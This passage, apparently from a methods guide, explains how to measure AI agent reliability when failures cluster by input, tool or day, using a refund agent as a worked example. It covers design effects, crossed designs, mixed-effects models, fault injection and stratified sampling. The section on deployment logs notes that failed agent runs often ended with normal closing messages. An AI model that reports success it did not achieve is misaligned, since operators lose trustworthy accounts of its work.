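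The 6% limit holds for any correlation between runs of the same input, because the tester could count only the first run of each, and those 50 runs are independent if the inputs were chosen independently. The true limit may be lower. With a ρ of 0.6 and success rates that follow a beta distribution, it would be about 2%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, since every outcome is the same, and so has to take a value from other data or use the 6%.

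Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact limit together with one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial. Kaur advises against dividing the number of runs by the design effect and applying the rule of three to the result, because the design effect corrects a variance and doesn't produce a real count of trials. In this case, that shortcut gives 3/81, or 3.7%, which matches neither the safe limit nor the one from the beta distribution.

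To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 successes without a failure, according to *R-BED* (2026). A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. These figures assume independent trials. If repeated runs on the same input might always give the same result, they don't count as extra trials, so the tester needs 299 different inputs for the 1% limit.

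Correlation between successive runs can widen the uncertainty even more. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers conventional software that passes 100,000 tests in a row. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper limit on its failure rate is about 4 in 100,000. In the paper's model of correlated tests, the limit rises to 1 in 10 for an assessor who initially saw only a 0.35% chance that outcomes were positively correlated. That figure is the worst case consistent with the assessor's suspicion, not a forecast. The clean record strengthens the suspicion, because a system that fails in long bursts can also pass very long series of tests between them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can state such doubts explicitly instead of assuming independence.

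### Good averages and bad days

Clustering also affects what an average means for users. Suppose the refund agent handles 200 requests a day and has to succeed on 98% of them over a year. It would still meet that target if the payment service went down for five whole days and all 1,000 requests on those days failed, as long as it failed on no more than 460 of the other 72,000, or one or two on a typical day. It would also meet the target if it failed on every request from 2% of customers and never on anyone else's, provided all customers made equally many requests.

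If failures were independent, daily counts would follow a binomial distribution. For rare failures, this is close to the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With an average of four failures a day, a day with 12 or more would come only once every three or four years. Counts that vary more than they would under these distributions are called *overdispersed*.

A simple test for overdispersion needs only the daily counts. Suppose that on ten days, each with 200 refunds, the agent fails 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 17, 3, 2, 5 and 1 times. The mean is 4, a failure rate of 2%. The squared differences between the counts and the mean add up to 202. Dividing this by the binomial variance, 200 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92, gives 51.5. If failures were independent, the result would be around 9 (the number of days minus one), and by the chi-squared distribution it would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. A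 value of 51.5 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

Dividing 51.5 by 9 gives an estimated design effect of 5.7 for runs grouped by day. The implied ρ is only (5.7 − 1)/199, or 0.024, but with 200 refunds per day, it still raises the standard error of the failure rate from 0.31 to 0.75 points. Without the sixth day, the test statistic is 5.6, compared with about 8 expected by chance, so the overdispersion comes entirely from that one bad day.

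As with Aident AI's log, the counts don't show why a day was bad. A change in the mix of requests, such as more gift-card refunds after Christmas, could produce the same result as an outage. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the design effect from the same ratio of variances, but first separates correct from incorrect items because mixing them would make an accurate model look strongly correlated. A developer can similarly repeat the test for each type of request.

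### Too few groups

All these corrections need a reasonable number of groups. One of the ten days above was bad, and the long-run failure rate depends mainly on how often such days occur. The usual exact 95% interval for that frequency runs from one day in 400 to nearly every second day. Adding more refunds to each of the ten days would hardly narrow it.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise Miller's approach for this reason. Like the ordinary standard error, the clustered version relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate less than 95% of the time, and the bootstrap also did poorly. The bootstrap can only redraw groups already in the sample, so if the sample has no awkward requests, the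 redrawn samples won't have any either.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which starts with a broad range of possible success rates and correlations and narrows it using the results. Of the methods they tried, only this one gave accurate intervals for clustered questions at every sample size. It had an advantage, because the simulated data came from the same model it assumes. They report that it generally did no worse than the standard methods under different assumptions about the likely success rates. They agree that the standard methods work well with thousands of questions.

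A simpler adjustment is to widen the interval using the t-distribution. With 50 groups, the 95% margin is 2.01 standard errors, close to the usual 1.96, but with ten groups it is 2.26 and with five it is 2.78. For the ten days of refunds, this gives a failure rate of 2% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. That interval is probably still too narrow, because this method relies on roughly bell-shaped variation between days and these data contain one extreme value.

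The total number of groups can make an estimate look more precise than it is if only a few of them affect the answer. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, criticizes people for drawing sweeping conclusions about AI progress from "just 14 samples". Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Resampling whole tasks would show how much the horizon depends on those few longer tasks, but it wouldn't make the estimate more precise.

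No method can estimate this uncertainty from a single group. A thousand refunds run in one afternoon don't show how much results vary between afternoons, so we can't use them to calculate a margin of error for the rest of the year.

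## Which measurement designs can capture the clustering?

A test can measure how failures cluster by input type, tool or day only if it varies that factor independently of the others. If a tester runs all the gift-card refunds on Monday and all the partial returns on Tuesday, a poor result on Monday could come from the requests or from the day, and the tester can't tell which by adding more runs on the same schedule. To find out whether one error causes another, the tester has to insert errors on purpose. The evidence here comes from benchmarks and simulations, not from deployment, and the refund figures are made up to show the arithmetic.

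A test also needs to run each task more than once to measure random noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". If an agent fails its only attempt at a gift-card refund on a Monday, nobody can tell whether it always fails such requests on Mondays or failed this one by chance.

### A crossed design

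In a crossed design, the same inputs run under different conditions and on different days. Suppose a tester picks 30 families of refund request, such as gift-card orders and damaged goods, and writes three wordings of each. Each of the 90 wordings runs on four of ten test days, on a rotating schedule. On each of those days it runs twice with the tools working normally and twice with injected faults. That makes 90 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,440 runs. Running every wording on all ten days would take 3,600 runs.

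The rotating schedule works because the days share many of their requests. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 30,000 runs from agent leaderboards with many missing combinations. They warn that when parts of a design are unconnected, a statistical model can still produce estimates for them, but those estimates come from the model's assumptions, not the data.

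Every run also has to start from the same state, or an earlier run could affect a later one. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software before each run. One model's scores still varied between 0 and 0.68 across three runs of the same task, and because of the reset, differences in starting state can't explain that variation.

When failures cluster, some pairs of runs have the same outcome more often than they would if the runs were independent. Suppose 90% of the 720 runs with normal tools succeed. Two unrelated runs should then both succeed 81% of the time. The table shows what the tester might find for other pairs.

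| What the two runs share | Both succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.0% |
| The day | 81.2% |
| The request family | 84.0% |
| The family and the wording | 85.5% |
| The family, the wording and the day | 85.7% |

Subtracting one row from another gives the variance each factor contributes. Families contribute 0.030 (84.0% minus 81.0%), wordings 0.015 and days 0.002. The variance of a single outcome is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the remaining 0.043 is noise. Zhao used the same kind of comparison to test whether METR's runs agreed more often when they started together. If the last row were well above 85.7%, some requests would be failing only on particular days, perhaps because a service that checks gift-card balances was down.

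Rabanser and colleagues measured the effects of paraphrases, tool faults and altered formats separately. Testing these changes in combination would also show whether an agent that can handle a rephrased request or a faulty tool alone can handle both at once.

### Another input or another repeat?

If the tester samples families, wordings and days at random and spreads the runs evenly, the variance of the measured success rate is

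variance = σ²(family)/F + σ²(wording)/W + σ²(day)/D + σ²(residual)/N

F is the number of families, W the total number of wordings, D the number of days and N the number of runs. More runs reduce only the last term unless they also include new families, wordings or days. The next table uses the variances from the refund example.

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 families, 90 wordings, 10 days | 720 | 3.8 points |
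| Same, with twice the repeats | 1,440 | 3.7 points |
| Same, with twice the days | 1,440 | 3.6 points |
| Same, with twice the wordings per family | 1,440 | 3.6 points |
| Same, with twice the families | 1,440 | 2.9 points |
| 720 families, one run each, over 10 days | 720 | 1.8 points |
| 720 families, one run each, on one day | 720 | 4.6 points |

Doubling the repeats barely reduces the standard error here. The last design has the largest standard error, even though it covers 720 families, because all its results come from a single day. The tester wouldn't notice the problem, since the usual calculation from that day's results would give a standard error of only 1.1 points.

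New inputs cost money to write and check, so repeats can still be the better buy. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the number of runs per input that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

R = √(residual variance / input variance × cost of a new input / cost of a run)

In the refund example, a request from a new family has an input variance of 0.030 + 0.015 = 0.045. If the request costs $20 to write and check, and each run costs 50 cents, the best number of runs per request is about six. If the tester can copy requests from a log and check each one for 50 cents, one run per request is best. On the paper's 99 coding problems, even unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The paper recommends doing two or three runs per problem in a pilot, which is enough to estimate the noise, and then spending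 the rest of the budget on new problems.

Using more benchmarks also helped in the leaderboard data. Hardy and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000. The researchers project that running fewer tasks, divided evenly among the benchmarks, would be about as reliable as the full run for $19,000, and that 14 tasks per benchmark would still give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100.

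Repeated runs matter more when comparing two agents. Both agents face the same requests, so much of the variation between requests cancels out, and random noise makes up more of the remaining variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a published improvement of two or three points may be noise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested different agent configurations on scientific tasks and found that about 54% of the variance in scores was run-to-run noise.

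Some uncertainty comes from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and doesn't shrink with more inputs or repeats. A scaffold works better with some models than others, and most of the leaderboard benchmarks included only two scaffolds, with none including more than three. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. This limit matters to someone choosing a model for use with many scaffolds. A company that will deploy one particular model with one scaffold can hold both fixed, and the same benchmarks ranked these combinations with a reliability of at least 0.935.

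### How many days to test

Measuring how much success varies between days requires testing on many days. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly patterns explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. They explain only around 2% of the variance in single answers, which contain random noise that averaging mostly removes. But the estimated pattern varies by 14 points on a 100-point scale between its best and worst times, and a test at one time of day can't average out that difference.

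This was one older model on one problem, without tools. *GardenBench* (2026), which repeats the same tests every day, found that scores fluctuated enough from day to day in late August 2026 to change the ranking of models. The two DeepSeek V4 models varied most, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were fairly steady. Random noise can also reorder models with similar scores, so a changed ranking doesn't prove that a model was better or worse that day. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 over five days and found its average results fairly stable, though five days are too few to catch an uncommon bad day.

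A handful of levels is rarely enough to estimate any source of variation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models with four scaffolds on four benchmarks and estimated the reliability of the models' scores at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The ten days in the refund example would also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary from day to day. I would vary the hour and spread the days over several weeks, because ten consecutive days could all fall before or after a faulty update.

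### The mixed-effects logistic model

Comparing pairs of runs becomes awkward when some combinations have more runs than others. A mixed-effects logistic model handles this by estimating all the factors together:

log-odds of success = baseline + tool condition + family + wording + day

If the chance of success is p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a 90% chance corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2. The effect of injected faults is a *fixed effect*, a single number that the model estimates directly. Families, wordings and days are *random effects*, which means the model treats those in the test as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each population varies.

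The table gives made-up estimates for the refund agent. Each range runs from one standard deviation below average to one above, with everything else held at typical values.

| Term | Estimate | Success rate | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, normal tools | 2.2 | 90% | Use as the reference point |
| Injected faults | −1.2 | 73% | Improve retries and checks |
| Family | standard deviation 1.5 | 67% to 98% | Fix the worst families or send them to a person |
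| Wording | standard deviation 0.5 | 85% to 94% | Have the agent restate the request before acting |
| Day | standard deviation 0.3 | 87% to 92% | Monitor daily results and arrange a backup |

The model can also include interactions, such as a separate effect of faults for each request family. An operator might then find that faults mostly harm gift-card refunds, which depend on an extra service. Hardy and colleagues found signs of an interaction between tasks and scaffolds. They estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depended more on the choice of scaffold than on the model. An operator who changes the scaffold should therefore recheck each request family, even if the overall success rate stays the same.

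*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a simpler version with one random effect for each prompt, so that repeated answers to a prompt don't count as independent evidence. It reports effects, such as that of web search, as odds ratios. In the refund example, the fault effect of −1.2 would be an odds ratio of about 0.3, so faults would cut the odds of success by about 70%.

These estimates are easy to misread. As with METR's time horizons, typical and average results differ. The agent succeeds 90% of the time on a typical request, but only about 82% of the time overall with normal tools. The intraclass correlation is also different on the log-odds scale. The logistic curve fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or 3.29, so the correlation for runs in the same family is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 3.29), or 38%. The design effect formula uses the correlation between the pass-or-fail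 outcomes themselves, so 38% is the wrong value to put in it.

### Planting errors on purpose

In logs of ordinary runs, errors can appear to cause one another when they don't. The refund agent in the earlier example gets 0.1% of actions wrong on ordinary requests and 49.1% wrong on the awkward tenth of requests. For any given request, its actions are independent. But if one action in a run is wrong, the chance that any other action is wrong rises from 5% to 48%, because the request is probably an awkward one.

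An experiment removes this effect. The tester pauses runs at action 3 and copies each one. The tester then replaces the order number with a wrong one in the first copy, makes a harmless edit of about the same size in the second, and lets both continue. The request is the same in each pair, so any average difference in later mistakes comes from the planted error. In the example, both copies would get 5% of their later actions wrong on average, and the apparent contagion would disappear.

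Sinha and colleagues and Serval planted errors this way in simple arithmetic and record-keeping tasks. With a refund agent, the tester should count actions that correctly follow from the wrong order number separately from new mistakes. This is because refetching the number could prevent the first kind but might not prevent the second.

The same experiment measures recovery, because the tester can count how many runs with a planted error still end with the right refund. The result applies only to the kind of error planted. An agent might easily catch an order number with a missing digit but miss one that belongs to another customer. Planted errors should therefore resemble the agent's own mistakes, and it helps to insert them both early and late in a run.

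### Cutting one task to several lengths

Repeated runs of METR's tasks can't show whether the risk of failure rises during a task, because no task appears at more than one length. A tester can stop the refund task after action 10, check whether everything is correct at that point, and compare the result with full 20-action runs on the same request.

Suppose a refund request takes 20 actions. The first ten all succeed in 90% of runs, and all 20 succeed in 72%, so the second half succeeds in 80% of the runs that reach it without an error. To find out why the second half fails more often, the tester prepares a correct half-finished refund and has a fresh agent complete it. If the fresh agent also succeeds 80% of the time, the later actions are harder. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the long history is probably causing the extra failures, and the developer should consider splitting the task.

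The tester has to make this comparison separately for each request, because averaging over easy and hard requests can make a constant risk look like a falling one. With only a few runs per request, the tester can use Zhao's method and compare how often two short runs both succeed with how often one run of twice the length succeeds. Here the tester doesn't have to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued, though the two halves of the long run still have to be equally hard.

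### Breaking tools on purpose

In ordinary logs, a tool's faults may coincide with other causes of failure. The payment service might fail most often during a sale, when customers also send more complicated requests. Injecting faults into randomly chosen runs separates the effect of the fault from the effect of the requests.

The pattern of faults matters as much as their number. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a fixed probability of 0.2. If each call fails independently at that rate, a retry will usually work, but during an outage it won't. A tester who wants to know how an agent handles outages should therefore make some faults last for the whole run. Other runs should include a call that takes effect but returns an error, since an agent that retries such a call can pay a customer twice.

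Service logs can show how often faults happen in real use, which injection tests don't measure. Suppose that in injection tests the agent completes 92% of tasks with working tools, 85% when one call briefly fails and 10% during an outage. If the logs show that 3% of runs meet a brief fault and 1% an outage, the expected success rate is 0.96 × 92% + 0.03 × 85% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 91%. Combining injection tests with logs is especially useful for rare outages, which a tester could wait months to observe.

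### Turning traces into a Markov chain

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le propose estimating an agent's reliability from traces, which record each step the agent takes during a run. They fit a Markov chain, a statistical model in which a run moves between a small number of states and its next move depends only on the current state.

The software describes each step by features such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry. It groups similar steps into states such as "planning" or "handling an error", then counts how often each state leads to each other state. Success and failure are *absorbing* states, which a run never leaves.

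To avoid treating an unseen move as impossible, the method adds one to every count. With m states plus success and failure, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(moves from i to j + 1) / (all moves from i + m + 2)

This matters for rarely visited states. In a chain with five states, a move that never happened in ten visits to a state still gets a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

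Suppose a planning step is followed by more planning 80% of the time, by a tool error 10%, by success 9% and by failure 1%. After an error, the agent returns to planning 60% of the time, meets another error 20% and fails 20%. Let S be the chance of eventual success from planning and E the chance from an error. Then

S = 0.8S + 0.1E + 0.09

E = 0.6S + 0.2E

The solution is S = 72% and E = 54%. If a backup tool raised the chance of returning to planning from 60% to 70% and halved the chance of failure, S would rise to 80%. The chain also gives the chance of success within any number of steps. A developer can use such calculations to choose which changes to test, but the backup tool might alter the agent's behavior in ways the chain doesn't represent.

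The method includes two checks of fit. One uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. The other tests whether a chain whose next step also depends on the previous state fits the traces better, after a penalty for its extra parameters. Both checks are needed. In 15 simulated sets of traces whose next step depended on the last two states, the first check never detected the problem and the second always did.

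Those checks matter because clustering can easily break the chain's assumptions. The chain gives every run in the same state the same chance of success, whether the agent has just met its first error on an ordinary request or its fifth on a gift-card refund. A tester could fit a separate chain for each request family or include the number of earlier errors in the state, but either change leaves fewer traces for each estimate. The paper's basic formulas for repeated runs also assume independence, which its theorem on correlated trials shows to be unsafe.

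The method has been validated only on simulated traces. Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 traces for each of seven artificial agent systems, modeled on MAST, a public catalogue of failures in multi-agent software. They fitted a chain to half of the traces and predicted the other half. The predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by a given step differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, and the step-count check passed for all seven systems. But the traces were generated by a Markov chain with some noise added, so the result shows that the software can recover a chain when there is one, not that real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le also apply the formulas to transition rates derived from MAST's published summaries, but only as an illustration. They leave raw traces from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work and use none from deployed agents.

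### What to log in deployment

An operator of a deployed agent can't run every request under every condition, but good logs make some of the same comparisons possible.

| What to log | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Type of request, number of demands, missing details, wording | Failures that gather on certain inputs |
| Each tool call, its arguments and response, and the tool's version | Failures that gather on one tool or follow its update |
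| Versions and settings of the model and scaffold | Changes in the agent itself |
| Start time, hosting provider and customer account | Bad periods, and customers with a faulty set-up |
| Errors so far, retries and timeouts | Errors that follow other errors |
| Final state of the affected records | Whether the task succeeded |

The log has to include successful runs as well as failures, or the operator can't calculate failure rates. It also needs to record retries and timeouts, which are easy to forget. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists both among the causes of variation between runs that most benchmarks don't measure.

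The operator must judge success from the records the agent was supposed to change, not from the agent's own report. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, most failed runs ended with a normal closing message. For a refund, the operator's software should check that the payment ledger shows exactly one payment of the right amount to the right customer, and that nothing else changed. It should apply rules fixed before the run and read the ledger directly, because relying on the same tool response as the agent could lead both to the same error.

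Some outcomes need judgment, such as whether a photograph shows real damage. If a language model grades them, its mistakes may cluster too. A grader that misunderstands the gift-card policy will misjudge every gift-card refund, and grading more of them won't help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about benchmarks, where only more graders can average out the differences between graders. People should check a sample of its grades from each type of request.

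### Sampling real traffic

Thorough checks are expensive, so the operator may be able to check only a few hundred runs. Dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each is better than reviewing only the runs that customers complain about, which would miss failures that nobody noticed.

Suppose 90% of refunds are ordinary, 8% involve gift cards and 2% involve foreign currency. The operator checks 100 of each and finds success rates of 98%, 80% and 60%. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives 0.90 × 98% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 60%, or 95.8%. An unweighted average would give 79%, which understates the agent's reliability on real traffic.

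Equal samples from each stratum are good for finding weak spots, because a simple random sample of 300 refunds would include only about six in foreign currency. But equal samples are slightly worse for estimating the overall rate, with a standard error of 1.3 points compared with 1.2 for the simple random sample. If the overall rate matters most, the best split is about 225 ordinary refunds, 57 with gift cards and 18 in foreign currency, which lowers the standard error to 1.0. These figures treat the runs as independent within each stratum, so the operator should spread each sample over many days and customers.

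The strata make the estimate easy to update when traffic changes. If gift-card refunds rise to 25% after Christmas and ordinary ones fall to 73%, the expected success rate drops to 92.7%. This assumes that the agent's reliability within each stratum hasn't changed. To check, the operator can rerun a fixed set of requests every week. Rabanser and colleagues also call for repeated testing over time. If the success rate falls on live traffic but holds steady on the fixed set, the traffic has probably changed. If it falls on both, the agent or its tools are the more likely cause.

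Rare failures remain hard to measure. Sampling more heavily from strata where failures seem likely helps only if the operator knows which strata those are. When failures are scattered thinly among ordinary requests, the operator has to check many different requests to measure them.

### Testing on unseen inputs

A reliability prediction can look accurate just because it is tested on the same requests it was based on. Suppose a tester runs each request 20 times, sets aside four of the runs, and predicts their results from the other 16. The predictions will usually be good because runs of the same request tend to agree, but this doesn't test how well the method predicts results for new requests.

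The tester should hide a whole request family, fit the statistical model to the other families, and compare its prediction with the hidden results. Repeating this for each family shows how far off the predictions tend to be. The same method works for tools. If the company plans to add a second payment service, the tester can hide all runs that used one existing tool and check how well a model fitted to the other runs predicts their results.

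Such predictions may be very imprecise. In the mixed-effects example, the standard deviation between families is 1.5, so an unseen family could plausibly have a success rate anywhere from 32% to 99%. An operator who sees a range that wide should test each new type of request before letting the agent handle it alone.

Hardy and colleagues tested whether their estimates of model ability carried over to four benchmarks outside their data. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The estimates had a mean τ of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores. Three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A good ranking doesn't guarantee that the predicted success rates are right.

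### What a reliability report should state

- What counted as success, and how the tester checked it in the final state.
- The versions and settings of the model, scaffold and tools.
- How many input families, inputs, days and runs the test included, and how the tester chose the inputs.
- The success rate for whole runs, with an interval that allows for clustering, and the rates for the worst families and tool conditions.
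- How many tasks the agent always, sometimes and never completed, and the number of runs per task.
- How much of the variation came from inputs, days and residual noise, and which factors the test held fixed.
- How often the agent recovered from planted errors and injected faults.
- The traffic mix behind any overall figure, and how well the results predicted families left out of the analysis.
- For any product estimate, whether p is a pooled rate or counts only actions before the first error.
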